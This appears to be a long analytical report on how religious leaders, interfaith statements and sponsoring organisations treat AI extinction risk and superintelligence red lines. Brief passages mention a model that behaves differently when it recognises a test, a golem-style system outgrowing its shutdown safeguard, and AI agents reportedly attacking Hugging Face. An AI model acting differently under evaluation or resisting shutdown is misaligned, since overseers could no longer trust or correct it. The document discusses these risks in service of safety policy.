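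In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, the philosopher Stefan Riedener draws on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas to argue that Christians have reason to reduce the risk of human extinction. He limits his case to extinction that people bring on themselves before any non-human intelligence has superseded them, because he finds the moral issues clearest there. This covers an AI-designed plague but not replacement by AI itself. A Christian who believes that only humans bear God's image could easily extend the argument to replacement, since no machine civilisation could then take humanity's place. Extending it would be harder for someone who thinks that a machine might also come to know God. One Quaker told Fenton and Shannahan that other Quakers would accept such a machine's spiritual life, because it wasn't their job to argue over "carbon or silicon".

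### Life, descendants and stewardship

The simplest religious case for preventing extinction rests on the sanctity of life. In the Mishnah, the oldest collection of rabbinic law, whoever destroys one life is like someone who has destroyed a whole world. The Qur'an likens the unjust killing of one person to killing all mankind. Applying this principle to AI requires no theory of AI. If killing one person is this grave, recklessly building something that could kill everyone is plainly forbidden, at least when the danger is real.

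The sanctity of life protects people who already exist, but it doesn't obviously cover those who would never be born if humanity went extinct, whom many secular thinkers consider the greater loss. Muslim jurists could draw on the medieval theologian al-Ghazali, who listed the protection of offspring alongside the protection of life among the purposes of Islamic law. The contemporary scholar Ezieddin Elmahjub, whose work Fenton and Shannahan summarise, proposes guiding AI by *maslaha*, a concept from the same legal tradition, which they translate as service of humanity. In their summary, Elmahjub does not apply the concept to extinction, but it could easily be extended to it.

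A Catholic priest with a background in electronic engineering is working on the same gap from the Christian side. *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* describes his doctoral research at Durham University on how his church can engage with longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority. Secular longtermists often multiply a small reduction in risk by an enormous number of future people, but many readers find this argument unmoving. The priest hopes that a Christian imagination can instead make people feel connected to their descendants, and so more willing to make sacrifices for them. This is plausible, because Christians already pray for and with people who died centuries ago. But feeling connected to descendants doesn't settle how much to sacrifice for them, and a Christian who puts eternal salvation first may think that a priest should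 spend his time helping people reach it.

Stewardship is a more familiar idea, but it can support either side. God puts Adam in the garden to tend and keep it, and Muslims often describe human beings as God's stewards on Earth. A steward who lets what he was entrusted with be destroyed has failed. Yet in Jesus's parable of the talents, the master punishes the servant who buried his money out of fear, and an AI developer could say that refusing to look for cures is the same fault. In *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities*, the Hindu leader Chinmay Pandya (2024) similarly hopes that AI will enhance human welfare, promote sustainability and advance spiritual evolution. The best answer to the developer is that a good steward takes some risks, but not the risk of losing everything in his care.

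### Idolatry, Babel and the golem

Religious critics of AI use "idolatry" for two different things, one of which is a present harm. Most of the British leaders whom Fenton and Shannahan interviewed worried about dependence on chatbots and social media, which the researchers discuss as a new idolatry. The Jewish and Christian signatories of October 2025 had a similar concern when they refused to worship AI. This kind of idolatry also matters for safety, because people who revere a system are unlikely to switch it off. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that giving AI models religious force, or surrendering human judgement to them, is "a real safety issue", as quoted in a Wall Street Journal column that Mint republished.

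Idolatry can also mean building the machine in the first place. The Premier Christianity article calls it idolatrous to launch "competitive experiments against the mind of God". At a Vatican forum in October 2024, Max Tegmark similarly urged the Catholic Church to distinguish helpful tools from the pursuit of a "digital god" that people could lose control of, according to the Future of Life Institute, which he leads.

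The great advantage of idolatry as an argument for a red line is that it doesn't depend on probabilities. If building a rival to God is wrong, it is wrong even when the chance of disaster is one in a million. But idolatry is a bad guide to which systems are dangerous, because many people could worship a harmless chatbot, and a superintelligence that nobody worshipped could kill everyone. The argument also leads to a permanent ban, whereas the red line of October 2025 is conditional.

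The Tower of Babel, which Pope Leo used in his encyclical, is a warning against overreach, but nobody in the story dies. The story is also an awkward model for slowing AI. God stops the tower by leaving its builders unable to work together, but the rival companies and governments building AI would have to cooperate more to stop.

The Jewish legend of the golem, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life, is much closer to what AI researchers fear. In the version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the golem does housework and grows bigger every day. Its maker can stop it by rubbing out the first letter of a word on its forehead, which changes the Hebrew for "truth" into "dead". One man lets his golem grow until he can no longer reach its forehead. He tells it to pull off his boots and wipes the letter away when it bends down, but the clay collapses and crushes him.

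Without ever rebelling, the golem grows too big for a safeguard that worked when it was small, and its owner doesn't act until the only remaining way to stop it is dangerous. A developer could learn from this that a shutdown procedure that works on today's model may not work on a more powerful one. Gershom Scholem, a scholar of Jewish mysticism, made the connection to computers in 1965, when he spoke at the inauguration of an Israeli computer named after the golem and, partly joking, asked it to develop peacefully and not destroy the world. The legend doesn't establish that making a golem is wrong, however. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man, and Rabbi Zeira returns the creature to dust when it cannot speak, but nobody punishes Rava.

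In the Book of Abraham, a Latter-day Saint scripture, God tests a group of "intelligences" before trusting them with greater power. Patheos' *A Judgment Day for AIs* compares this with checking that a superintelligence is moral before relying on it. Latter-day Saints believe that people don't remember their life before birth, so they cannot simply behave well for an examiner they remember meeting. AI developers have no such assurance, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

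### What 28 British leaders talked about

These writers show that religious people can discuss extinction, and that trust in God or belief in rebirth does not determine their conclusions. The study by Fenton and Shannahan, of Coventry University, helps show whether the subject comes up when religious leaders talk about AI more generally.

The researchers interviewed leaders from six religions: Christianity, Islam, Hinduism, Buddhism, Judaism and Sikhism. Most were Christians, and Muslims were the next largest group. The interviews lasted about an hour each and produced nearly 293,000 words of transcript. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately, then compared their results. The researchers mostly looked for people who already knew something about AI rather than sampling at random, so the interviewees were better informed than ordinary believers or clergy.

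The leaders worried about invented scripture, deepfakes, radicalisation, loneliness, a declining ability to think and data centres' energy use. Almost all distrusted large technology companies, and the researchers describe the concentration of wealth and power in a few hands as "possibly the greatest threat" that the interviewees expressed. A Unitarian minister feared that a few people at the top were seeking "godhood" and would leave everyone else subjugated.

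Several leaders came close to discussing catastrophic risk. A leader of Churches Together in Britain and Ireland wanted religious groups to help avoid a "social catastrophe". A Church of England chaplain compared AI with nuclear fission and said that humanity stood at a similar threshold. A Unitarian leader spoke of an "existential threat", but meant the loss of people's moral confidence. None of the quoted leaders mentioned human extinction or a machine that resists its operators. The researchers quote only a small part of the transcripts, so someone may have raised either subject elsewhere in them.

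The study's design explains much of this. Its five research questions covered religious teaching, the use of AI by religious communities, pastoral work as jobs disappear, differences between religions, and ethical safeguards, but not catastrophe. The researchers concentrated on the effects of AI "in the here and now" and tried to avoid what they called speculative, esoteric issues, such as AI consciousness and the "AI singularity", a supposed point at which AI progress runs beyond human control. They also started from the British government's description of AI as a "chronic risk", meaning one that develops gradually. Fenton and Shannahan (2025), in *Critical Review of Literature Report*, had listed the same five questions before completing the interviews, so the omission was not a response to what the leaders said.

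Consciousness was also on the list of subjects to avoid, yet the leaders talked about it at length. They could presumably have raised extinction too if it had worried them as much. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the interviews covered whether a robot could ever serve as a priest or an imam, which leads naturally to a discussion of souls, and no question led as naturally to extinction.

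Religious belief explains the silence about extinction less well. If trust in providence were the reason, some leaders would probably say that God will not let AI destroy humanity, but none of the printed quotations contains that argument. People who expected God to prevent disasters would also worry less about social collapse than these leaders do. Belief could still make extinction seem too remote to mention, but the study offers no evidence of this.

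One interview makes the agenda explanation more convincing. The researchers quote a representative of "Christian Action Research and Engagement", evidently the British charity CARE, who called AI "fundamentally a good thing" and talked about teaching children to use it critically. The charity's website discusses the Center for AI Safety's 2023 warning about extinction. The charity clearly knew about the warning and had no religious objection to repeating it, but its representative was answering questions about something else.

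Religious leaders discuss advanced AI when an organiser makes it the subject. In July 2025 the All Africa Conference of Churches, with support from the Future of Life Institute, brought 25 bishops and archbishops to Nairobi for sessions that covered the threat the race towards AGI poses to African societies. That November, Latter-day Saint scholars and leaders met in Salt Lake City to consider AI risks within their theology. The institute's short accounts don't include either group's conclusions about extinction, but they show that both groups were willing to talk about the technology that might cause it.

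Distrust of leading figures in AI may also hinder talk of extinction. One evangelical told the Coventry researchers that most of them are "either transhumanists or longtermists" with a definite agenda. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Religious leaders who associate extinction warnings with such people may distrust the warnings even if their own faith doesn't conflict with them. Asking leaders directly whether AI could end humanity, and whether God would allow it, would be a better test.

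### Preaching about the end times

Some Christians talk readily about AI and catastrophe because they already expect a catastrophe. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God" and linked AI surveillance to the Book of Revelation, the New Testament's prophecy of the end times. He said he had heard no greater anxiety about anything, including war and the economy, in roughly 50 years of preaching.

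He isn't frightened himself. Mint reports that he is ready for the rapture, when believers expect Christ to take them up to heaven, but is troubled for "the other people that aren't ready". He hopes AI will find cures, and he agrees with President Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead.

*Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, published by the Christian website Life, Hope & Truth, is more explicit about extinction than any interfaith statement. It warns that AI in the wrong hands could kill millions and says that humanity will come to the brink of extinction. It cites Matthew 24, where Jesus foretells a time of suffering so great that nobody would survive if God did not cut it short. On this reading, catastrophe is certain but extinction will not happen. AI safety researchers generally think that catastrophe is uncertain, that people can prevent it, and that nobody will step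 in if they don't.

If prophecy has already settled the outcome, converting people before it arrives becomes the urgent task and a treaty on AI can look pointless, but the prophecy doesn't imply this. Later in the same chapter, Jesus says that nobody knows the day or the hour, so a believer cannot tell whether a particular danger belongs to the final one or is an ordinary disaster that people ought to prevent. Preachers who expect the end of the world still seek medical care. Hutchinson's case against a slowdown, at least as the column reports it, is about competition with China and doesn't depend on Revelation.

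Critics can describe secular warnings about AI as disguised end-times preaching. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, argues that implicit religious narratives may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to overstate the danger of AI compared with other risks, such as climate change. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change. A resemblance to Revelation is a good reason to check how he reached those figures, but it cannot show that they are wrong. Ord also differs from Hutchinson in what he wants people to do. He published his estimates to persuade governments to reduce the risk.

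## How organisers, signatories and the need for agreement shape the texts

Religious belief explains little of the silence about extinction, at least among the British leaders, so it makes sense to look at how joint statements are made. Statements differ in how many religions must agree, who convenes them, who else signs and when they are issued. Any of these differences could lead a statement to include or omit a risk.

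### What eleven religions can agree on

The more delegations that must agree on a text, the blander it should usually be. If each delegation could strike out any sentence and had a 5 percent chance of objecting to a given one, a sentence would survive two delegations about 90 percent of the time (0.95²). With eleven, the number of religions at Hiroshima, that falls to about 57 percent (0.95¹¹). Real delegations don't object at random, so these figures are only illustrative.

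The statements seem at first to fit this pattern. The Hiroshima texts do not mention superintelligence, while the interfaith red lines of 2025 came from two religions at a time, Christianity and Islam in Nigeria, and Christianity and Judaism in Rome.

Father Ciucci, a Vatican priest who helped coordinate the Hiroshima meeting, said it had been hard to get Jewish and Muslim representatives to sit together. The meeting took place nine months into the war in Gaza. He told Religion News Service, in an interview that Christian Today republished, that if religions sat down to discuss theology, "we will never get out of it alive", but that they could all sit at the table to do something for the good of humanity.

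His remark does more to explain the reasons signatories give than the risks they cover. IBM's Francesca Rossi said that nothing in the Rome Call takes the point of view of one religion. The Jewish and Christian leaders of 2025, by contrast, wrote that people are formed "in the image and likeness of our Creator", according to Christian Daily, and many Buddhists could not have signed that. But a rule that people must be able to switch off a machine is a practical request rather than a theological one, and Ciucci thought religions could work together on requests of that kind.

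The Hiroshima Appeal also suggests that large interfaith groups can agree on controversial demands. Its four partners called for the total abolition of nuclear weapons, which many religious people in nuclear-armed countries oppose. They probably found this easier than agreeing on a sentence about superintelligence, because religious bodies had taken positions on nuclear weapons decades earlier and representatives knew what they could sign. A bishop reading a draft about self-improving AI may have no such position to consult, so it is safer to leave the sentence out. This obstacle exists because the subject is new, not because the signatories disagree, and it should shrink as more religions study AI.

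Differing priorities are another problem. Rabbi Diana Gerson told AP after the New York roundtable that "religious communities see priorities differently". If one delegation cares most about children and another about weapons, the drafters can include both because the concerns don't conflict, but the text gets longer and each subject gets a smaller share of it. The ten-page Jewish-Christian statement looks like the result of such a process, which may help explain why it gives superintelligence only one sentence.

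The Pontifical Academy for Life finished the Rome Call in 2020, three years before Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it, so the need for agreement between religions cannot explain its wording. Each new religion could accept the text or decline it. Before the 2023 signing, Archbishop Paglia said he would invite "the great religions of the East" to sign in Japan, according to USCCB's *North Star*.

### What AI companies can sign

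Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call in February 2020. Omnes reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and IBM's Dario Gil were present when the Jewish and Muslim leaders signed. Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce joined later. It is fair to ask whether a text that needs AI developers' signatures can oppose building a kind of AI.

A company may agree to a statement that rules out a technology if it doesn't want to build that technology, or if its rivals also give it up. But a red line against AGI in the Rome Call would have been awkward for Microsoft, which had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI seven months before signing. OpenAI's declared aim was AGI, so Microsoft would have had to condemn its own investment.

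The companies' commercial reasons for signing also favoured a focus on present harms. IBM's John Kelly said that society will trust AI more when people see it "being built on a foundation of ethics", according to Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2020). Rossi said that technology firms' clients increasingly wanted reassurance about bias, discrimination and privacy. A bank buying loan-assessment software has good reason to ask about all three, but is unlikely to ask whether the software could end humanity. IBM had also published its own principles on trust and transparency in 2018, so signing the Call probably committed it to little that it had not already promised.

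A rule about shutdown would have been harder for IBM to accept. In its account of the Hiroshima meeting, IBM praises the open release of AI models, including its own. Once anyone can download a model, the developer can't recall the copies or switch them off. There are no reports that anyone proposed such a rule or that IBM objected to one.

Critics call programmes of this sort "ethics washing". According to The Next Web, their complaint is that companies publish vague promises without clear rules or means of enforcement, and use them to deflect criticism and ward off regulation. Smith, by contrast, told GeekWire that the more progress responsible companies make, and the broader the "big tent" for AI ethics, "the easier the path will be for law and regulation". He added that the Vatican decides which companies may join. Monsignor Pegoraro gave the Vatican's defence, saying that a company like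 Salesforce can put ethics into the "DNA" of AI from the design stage, according to the RenAIssance Foundation.

Both replies are good reasons for religious leaders to talk to companies, but not for companies to sign the document that sets the limits. The leaders could have written the limits and then asked companies to accept them, much as campaigners against autonomous weapons wrote their demands and took them to governments. The Pontifical Academy also has experience with controversial technologies. Its views have shaped the Catholic Church's positions on stem cell research, gene editing and cloning, according to Fortune (2020).

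The Hiroshima Appeal, which no company had to sign, offers a rough test of whether companies were holding religious leaders back. Four religious bodies presented it, and Pope Francis sent a message of his own. The leaders were bolder on autonomous weapons than the Rome Call, which has only general wording, but they were just as silent on superintelligence. Corporate signatures may therefore have softened what the Call says about war, but they are a poor explanation for its silence on superintelligence. Naming the danger is easier than giving up a product, and it was evidently acceptable to at least one senior executive, since Microsoft's chief technology officer had signed the 2023 warning about extinction.

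### The Future of Life Institute's religious programme

The Future of Life Institute justifies its work with religious groups by pointing out that about 84 percent of people subscribe to a traditional religion, while those who decide the future of AI hold "extremely unrepresentative beliefs". Since 2024 it has published essays by religious writers and has organised, supported or attended meetings with their leaders. Will Jones runs the programme. Besides workshops in Cambridge and Washington, the institute lists these meetings:

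| Date | Place | Who met | The institute's part | Joint text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Vatican | Participants in a Catholic forum on AI | Its president, Max Tegmark, spoke | None listed |
| November 2024 | Abuja | Nigerian Christian and Muslim leaders | Co-organiser | Communiqué that does not mention AGI |
| July 2025 | Nairobi | 25 African bishops and archbishops | Jones led sessions | None listed |
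| September 2025 | Vatican | AI researchers and others, led by Paolo Benanti | Tegmark took part | *Fraternity* appeal, with a prohibition on superintelligence |
| September 2025 | Haridwar, India | Politicians, academics, spiritual thinkers and AI experts | Partner of the Hindu host | None listed |
| November 2025 | Salt Lake City | Latter-day Saint scholars and leaders | Supported the organiser | None listed |

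Only one of these six meetings led directly to a red line, and AI researchers dominated that meeting. The meetings were not a very efficient way to collect religious signatures for a prohibition, if that was the institute's aim. But they also built relationships. Chinmay Pandya, who hosted the event in Haridwar, had written an essay for the institute 16 months earlier. His guests included the speaker of India's lower house, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

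### The American Security Foundation's summits

The American Security Foundation, which convened the Rome and Athens summits, has different interests. On its profile on The Giving Block, a donation website, the foundation argues that the best way to get controllable and ethical AI is for America and its allies to lead the technology. It researches bias in language models and gave an award to three mothers who are suing a chatbot company over harm to their children. It also manages a religious coalition on AI "security, safety, and alignment", works with a sister organisation to influence government policy, and plans a further summit in Jerusalem. Its founder, Tyler Deaton, told Deseret News that atheists help to fund the foundation because they too want models that are neutral about faith.

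Most of the Jewish-Christian statement matches these interests, including the passages on accuracy, bias and children. The Athens summit's studies of religious bias continued the same work. Superintelligence fits this programme less obviously. The statement's sentence about it closely resembles the Future of Life Institute's wording, in both its definition and its conditions. The two texts seem likely to share a source, though no published account identifies who drafted the sentence.

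### The evangelical letter and the phrases that came back

The letter that Christian leaders sent President Trump on 21 May 2025 shows more clearly how a phrase can spread. Johnnie Moore, who founded a public relations firm, led the effort with Samuel Rodriguez of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference. Fox News counted 18 signatories at the launch. Moore launched the letter at an event where he appeared on a panel with Tegmark and a Microsoft adviser on religious freedom. Future of Life Institute staff sent it to journalists, according to Perrigo, in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, and the text is on the institute's website as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025).

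The letter contrasts useful AI tools with machines that nobody can control. Tegmark had drawn a similar contrast at the Vatican seven months earlier. In October 2025, Moore repeated that part of the letter almost word for word in his comment on the institute's superintelligence statement, which Hardin reproduces. On the day the institute released the statement, the leaders in Rome wrote that AI can serve humanity only by "remaining a tool".

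"Pro-human" spread in much the same way. The institute used it in October 2025 and put it in the title of the declaration that a broad coalition announced in March 2026. Moore and the evangelical leader Walter Kim both endorsed that declaration, according to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. Participants in Athens closed with a vision of a "pro-human AI future" in May, and Kim (2026), in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, recommended a "pro-human worldview" in July. Some people may have arrived at such an ordinary expression independently, but Kim and Moore had both recently signed the declaration.

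Some of the same people also appear at several of these meetings and among the signatories. Rabbi Geoffrey Mitelman, who leads an organisation on science and religion, attended the Rome summit. A month later he signed a faith leaders' letter on preemption (federal law overriding state law), published by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). In January 2026 he attended the institute's New Orleans meeting on the Pro-Human Declaration. David Zvi Kalman of the Shalom Hartman Institute and the Latter-day Saint organiser Medlir Mema signed the same letter and attended the same meeting. Kalman had written for the institute in 2024, and Mema leads a group it supports. A researcher from the American Security Foundation also attended the New Orleans meeting. Similar wording in several statements is therefore weaker evidence of wide agreement than it would be if the people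 behind them were unconnected.

### Information or an outside agenda

Supporters of these programmes can argue that religious leaders need a danger explained to them before they can object to it. Deaton promised the leaders in Rome a course on AI so that they wouldn't feel "outgunned" on technical expertise, and one rabbi said participants would return to their pulpits with "newfound understanding and urgency". The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) describes a project to give pastors and imams practical tools for helping their communities with AI's risks. The Future of Life Institute supports the project.

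Some leaders brought their own ideas. Moore told the news agency AFP that it is "very perilous when individuals assume for themselves godlike powers" and decide for everyone else (Business Report, 2025). He and his co-signatories also wrote of the AI race, "We must win." The institute blames the current path of AI on a corporate race for profit, so its staff seem unlikely to have chosen those words. The signatories also wanted the president to convene an advisory council that included people of faith, which would have given religious leaders some influence of their own. The National Catholic Bioethics Center traces the inspiration for the Jewish-Christian statement to Pope Leo and the Rome Call.

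There is also substantial evidence of an outside agenda. In his biography for the New Orleans meeting, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, Jones said that his religious work gives the pro-human movement diversity, representation and "influential avenues for change". This describes religious communities as a means of building political momentum. The institute wrote the draft preamble. Organisations whose presidents had signed the Jewish-Christian statement left superintelligence out of their summaries of it, as one would expect if the idea mattered more to someone else. Kim is a partial exception, since he had given the institute his own comment against racing to build machines "we cannot control".

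Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the institute's efforts as "AI doomerism" that will help China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). If they are right, religious leaders received bad information, but whether they are right depends on the facts about AI, not on who sponsored the effort. A sponsor with an agenda can still give accurate information, as a doctor who campaigns against smoking does. Sponsorship becomes a problem when leaders hear only one side, or sign a finished draft without a real chance to change it. The published accounts of the Rome summit don't establish whether either happened.

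Applying this suspicion only to AI safety groups would also be unfair. PAX helped to found the secular campaign against killer robots before it promoted the 2014 declaration. UNIDIR, which works on disarmament, organised an interfaith dialogue on military AI in June 2026. If the involvement of campaigners is a reason to discount the 2025 red lines, it is also a reason to discount the 2014 weapons declaration.

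A sponsor does not always get what it wants, either. The G20 Interfaith Forum's association endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration, whose January draft included a prohibition on superintelligence. Jones also helped to write the forum's policy paper that spring. The paper still made no recommendation on AGI, perhaps because its drafters hoped to work with the Trump administration.

### Timing, and why the causes are hard to separate

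The Rome Call, published almost three years before ChatGPT, does not mention superintelligence. When Cisco signed it in April 2024, Paglia said that AI was "no longer a topic just for experts" (Holy See Press Office (2024)). The Addendum issued that July by the same academy and its partners does not mention superintelligence either, so the fame of chatbots was evidently not enough to get the topic included.

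The comparison below uses each text's higher rating for superintelligence or loss of control.

| Text | Date | Convener | Signatories besides religious leaders and bodies | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons declarations | 2014, 2021, 2023 | Peace and religious organisations | Two branches of a secular campaign in 2023 | General wording at most |
| Rome Call | 2020; other religions from 2023 | Pontifical Academy for Life | Microsoft, IBM, a UN agency, the Italian government | General wording |
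| Hiroshima Addendum and Appeal | July 2024 | The academy and its religious partners | None listed | General wording |
| Abuja communiqué | November 2024 | Two Nigerian religious bodies and the Future of Life Institute | None reported | Silent |
| Nigerian coalition's call | April 2025 | The same three organisations | Future of Life Institute, as a member | Measure requested |
| Jewish-Christian statement | October 2025 | American Security Foundation | Scholars and advocates | Measure requested |
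| Rome Declaration | July 2026 | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | Laureates, scientists, former heads of state | Measure requested |

It is doubtful whether the Rome Declaration is an interfaith statement. Adibuah reports in *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* that more than 200 people signed it. Inter Press Service's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026) includes religious leaders among those who adopted it, but the published text does not list any names.

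The texts changed sharply in 2025, but there are too few of them, and too much else changed at once, to say what caused the shift. AI was improving quickly, and its developers were talking openly about superintelligence. At the same time, AI safety campaigners and an American foundation took over much of the convening from the Vatican academy and the peace groups. Fewer religions took part, and no AI company is known to have signed the later interfaith texts.

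Nigeria comes closest to a controlled comparison. The same two religious bodies worked with the same institute both times, and within five months they went from not mentioning AGI to opposing uncontrollable AGI. The number of religions that had to agree stayed the same, and their theology can hardly have changed in that time. The leaders may have learned more about AI. But the institute had also gone from co-organising a meeting to joining the coalition, so it may have had more say in the text.

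Moore and Kim each signed two statements released on 22 October 2025. The institute's was a single sentence about superintelligence, while the foundation's ran to ten pages and included only one sentence on the subject. The signatories' beliefs were the same for both, but the convener made a large difference to how much attention the risk received, though not, in this case, to whether it appeared.

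Benanti's record is harder to interpret. In July 2024, at a meeting with Microsoft and IBM, he presented an Addendum that called for labels on synthetic media. In September 2025, working with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, he coordinated an appeal to prohibit superintelligence. The difference may reflect whom he was working with, or he may have changed his mind in the 14 months between.

Early drafts would be better evidence of who shaped the texts than further comparisons of finished versions. If the American Security Foundation's first draft already contained the sentence on superintelligence, the signatories accepted a convener's idea. If a pastor or a rabbi added it during the two days of discussion in Rome, the claim that outsiders set the agenda would be much weaker.

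## Can religious forums serve as a venue for frontier AI safety?

Whether a religious forum is a useful venue for frontier AI safety depends on the task. Religious forums are well placed to raise an issue, such as by introducing the public to a danger, and to state a norm. They can sometimes mobilise members or bring rivals together in private. They have little to offer on technical standards and almost nothing on verification work such as inspecting data centres.

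### The jobs of a venue

| Job | What it could mean for frontier AI | How well religious forums suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an issue | Asking in public whether AI research should run without people | Well |
| Stating a norm | Declaring that nobody may deploy a system its operators cannot shut down | Well, if the wording is specific |
| Mobilising members | Getting congregations to write to legislators about a bill | Fairly well, but largely untried |
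| Private contact between rival states | Letting American and Chinese officials discuss a slowdown without publicity | Occasionally, and rarely with China |
| Setting technical standards | Designing a test of whether a model accepts shutdown | Poorly, except on how much risk is acceptable |
| Verifying compliance | Checking how much computing power a company uses for training | Very poorly |

Religious leaders don't need engineering expertise to raise an issue, only an audience and a willingness to speak, but on frontier AI they have mostly followed others. In September 2026, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* introduced British evangelicals to the debate over whether AI could end humanity. By then, an Anthropic researcher had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The newspaper relayed researchers' warnings,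 a modest but useful service to readers who don't follow technology news.

Religious leaders are well suited to stating norms because they are used to saying that some acts are wrong whatever the benefits. A rabbi and an imam can say that nobody has the right to build uncontrollable AI without first asking, as an economist might, how much a rule against it would slow economic growth. Such a rule is less useful when companies can't tell whether they have broken it, as with the 2025 red line on developing superintelligence. Religious leaders could fix that by getting better wording from engineers.

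The best evidence that religious bodies can help rival states talk comes from Catholic diplomacy. In December 1978, Argentina and Chile were close to war over islands in the Beagle Channel when Pope John Paul II sent a cardinal to mediate, and the two countries signed a treaty in 1984. In 2014, Pope Francis wrote to Barack Obama and Raúl Castro, and the Vatican hosted their negotiators shortly before the two governments announced they would restore relations. Both times, the governments were willing to talk and the Catholic Church had deep roots on each side, but the Church has no comparable standing in China.

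Rival companies may be easier to bring together than rival states. Clarke reports that experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined religious leaders from several faiths at the assembly in the papal villa at Castel Gandolfo. But competition law still limits what rival companies may agree among themselves at such meetings.

Technical standards need people who can build AI systems and break them. The organisers of the April 2026 conference in California want to give such people a permanent meeting place. According to the Arms Control Association, they argue that developers, governments and security experts each have only part of the relevant knowledge and no standing forum in which to combine it. Several leading AI companies have endorsed the process, and a second conference is due in April 2027. A religious forum would be worse at developing technical standards, but it could contribute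 to one part of them, the level of risk that people should accept. Engineers may be able to show that a safeguard fails once in ten thousand attempts, but they have no special authority on whether that is good enough.

Verification is the job religious bodies are least able to do. They have no inspectors and no legal right to enter a data centre. Even governments would struggle, because military and civilian uses of AI are hard to tell apart, a point the Arms Control Association takes from work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Clergy also cannot always pass on what believers inside AI companies tell them. A Catholic priest, for example, may never repeat what he hears in confession, even if an engineer confesses that his team hid a failed safety test.

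### Reach, trust, borders and long life

The case for using religious forums has four premises: most people belong to a religion, they trust its leaders, religions span national borders, and religious institutions last long enough to work on a slow problem until it is solved. If all four were true, religious leaders could reach people and governments that scientists cannot.

Rabbi David Rosen says over 76 percent of people belong to a religion. He adds that churches, mosques and temples could carry ethical awareness directly to them, according to Religions for Peace. Other organisers have used higher figures of 84 and 85 percent, but all three measure religious affiliation, not how many people would act on what a religious leader told them about AI.

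The National Council of Churches, which brings together 37 American denominations, shows how large the gap could be. Its members have about 30 million people in 100,000 congregations, according to Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026). Suppose that a third of them are in church when their clergy speak about AI, that 30 percent of those present find the message convincing, and that one in a hundred of the convinced writes to Congress. The number of letters would be

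30,000,000 × 1/3 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 30,000.

These proportions are guesses, but they illustrate why membership numbers are a poor measure of influence. Thirty thousand letters, or about 56 for each member of Congress, would still be worth having.

The council has not yet tried anything like this. In October 2026 its governing board approved four statements, on religious freedom, a proposed livestreamed execution, Cuba and voting rights. The gathering also included a breakfast roundtable on AI, and Episcopal News Service reports that a longer meeting will follow in early 2027.

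Religious forums also have the weakest reach in China, one of the two countries that matter most for frontier AI safety. Surveys have found that only about one in ten adults there formally identifies with a religion, though many more visit temples or honour their ancestors.

Religious forums may contribute more to AI safety by reaching the people who build AI than by reaching the most people. Bishop Oscar Cantú, whose diocese of San José, California, includes Silicon Valley, says in Gina Christian's *'We all have a voice' on AI* that some of his pastors have begun holding conferences on AI because their parishioners work in the industry. A few hundred engineers who refused to automate AI research without a tested way to halt it could do more for safety than millions of sympathetic churchgoers.

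Trust in the clergy is too low to support the argument. In Gallup's 2024 survey, about 30 percent of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of clergy as high or very high, less than half the share in the mid-1980s. People may trust their own pastor more than clergy in general, but that would help only in congregations whose pastors chose to speak about AI.

Recent polls on religion and AI deal mainly with faith, not catastrophic risk. The research firm Barna surveyed 1,514 US adults and 442 Protestant pastors in late 2025. It found that 94 percent of pastors, 83 percent of practising Christians and 74 percent of all adults were concerned that AI could misinterpret Scripture, according to Christianity Daily's *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds*. Yet only 5 percent of pastors reject AI as a tool for interpreting difficult passages, The Pathway's *Most pastors wary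 of AI interpreting Scripture, but still use technology* (2026) reports. In a survey by Lifeway, a Southern Baptist organisation, 28 percent of Protestant churchgoers said they were not concerned about AI's influence on Christianity and 11 percent weren't sure, which leaves about 61 percent who were concerned, according to Baptist Press' *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings*.

Someone can fear a chatbot that misquotes scripture without ever having thought about humans losing control of AI. None of these results shows how likely religious people think a catastrophe is, or whether they would believe their clergy about it. Discouragingly, about a third of practising Christians told Barna that spiritual advice from AI can be as good as a pastor's, so some churchgoers already consider AI as good as clergy on the clergy's own subject. A more useful poll would ask believers how likely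 they think an AI catastrophe is, and whether a warning from their pastor, a scientist or a company would change their answer.

Persuasion may not be the main problem, however. Most Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute in 2025 already wanted superintelligence held back until scientists agree that it is safe. Religious groups could organise people who already hold this view by giving them a bill to support and a deadline for writing to lawmakers.

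Religious communities cross most national borders, but they may not have influence over the governments on both sides. Catholics, Muslims and Buddhists live under rival governments and still recognise members of their own religion abroad as fellow believers. Yet a Moscow Patriarchate official signed the 2014 weapons declaration, and Russia still obstructed the treaty talks.

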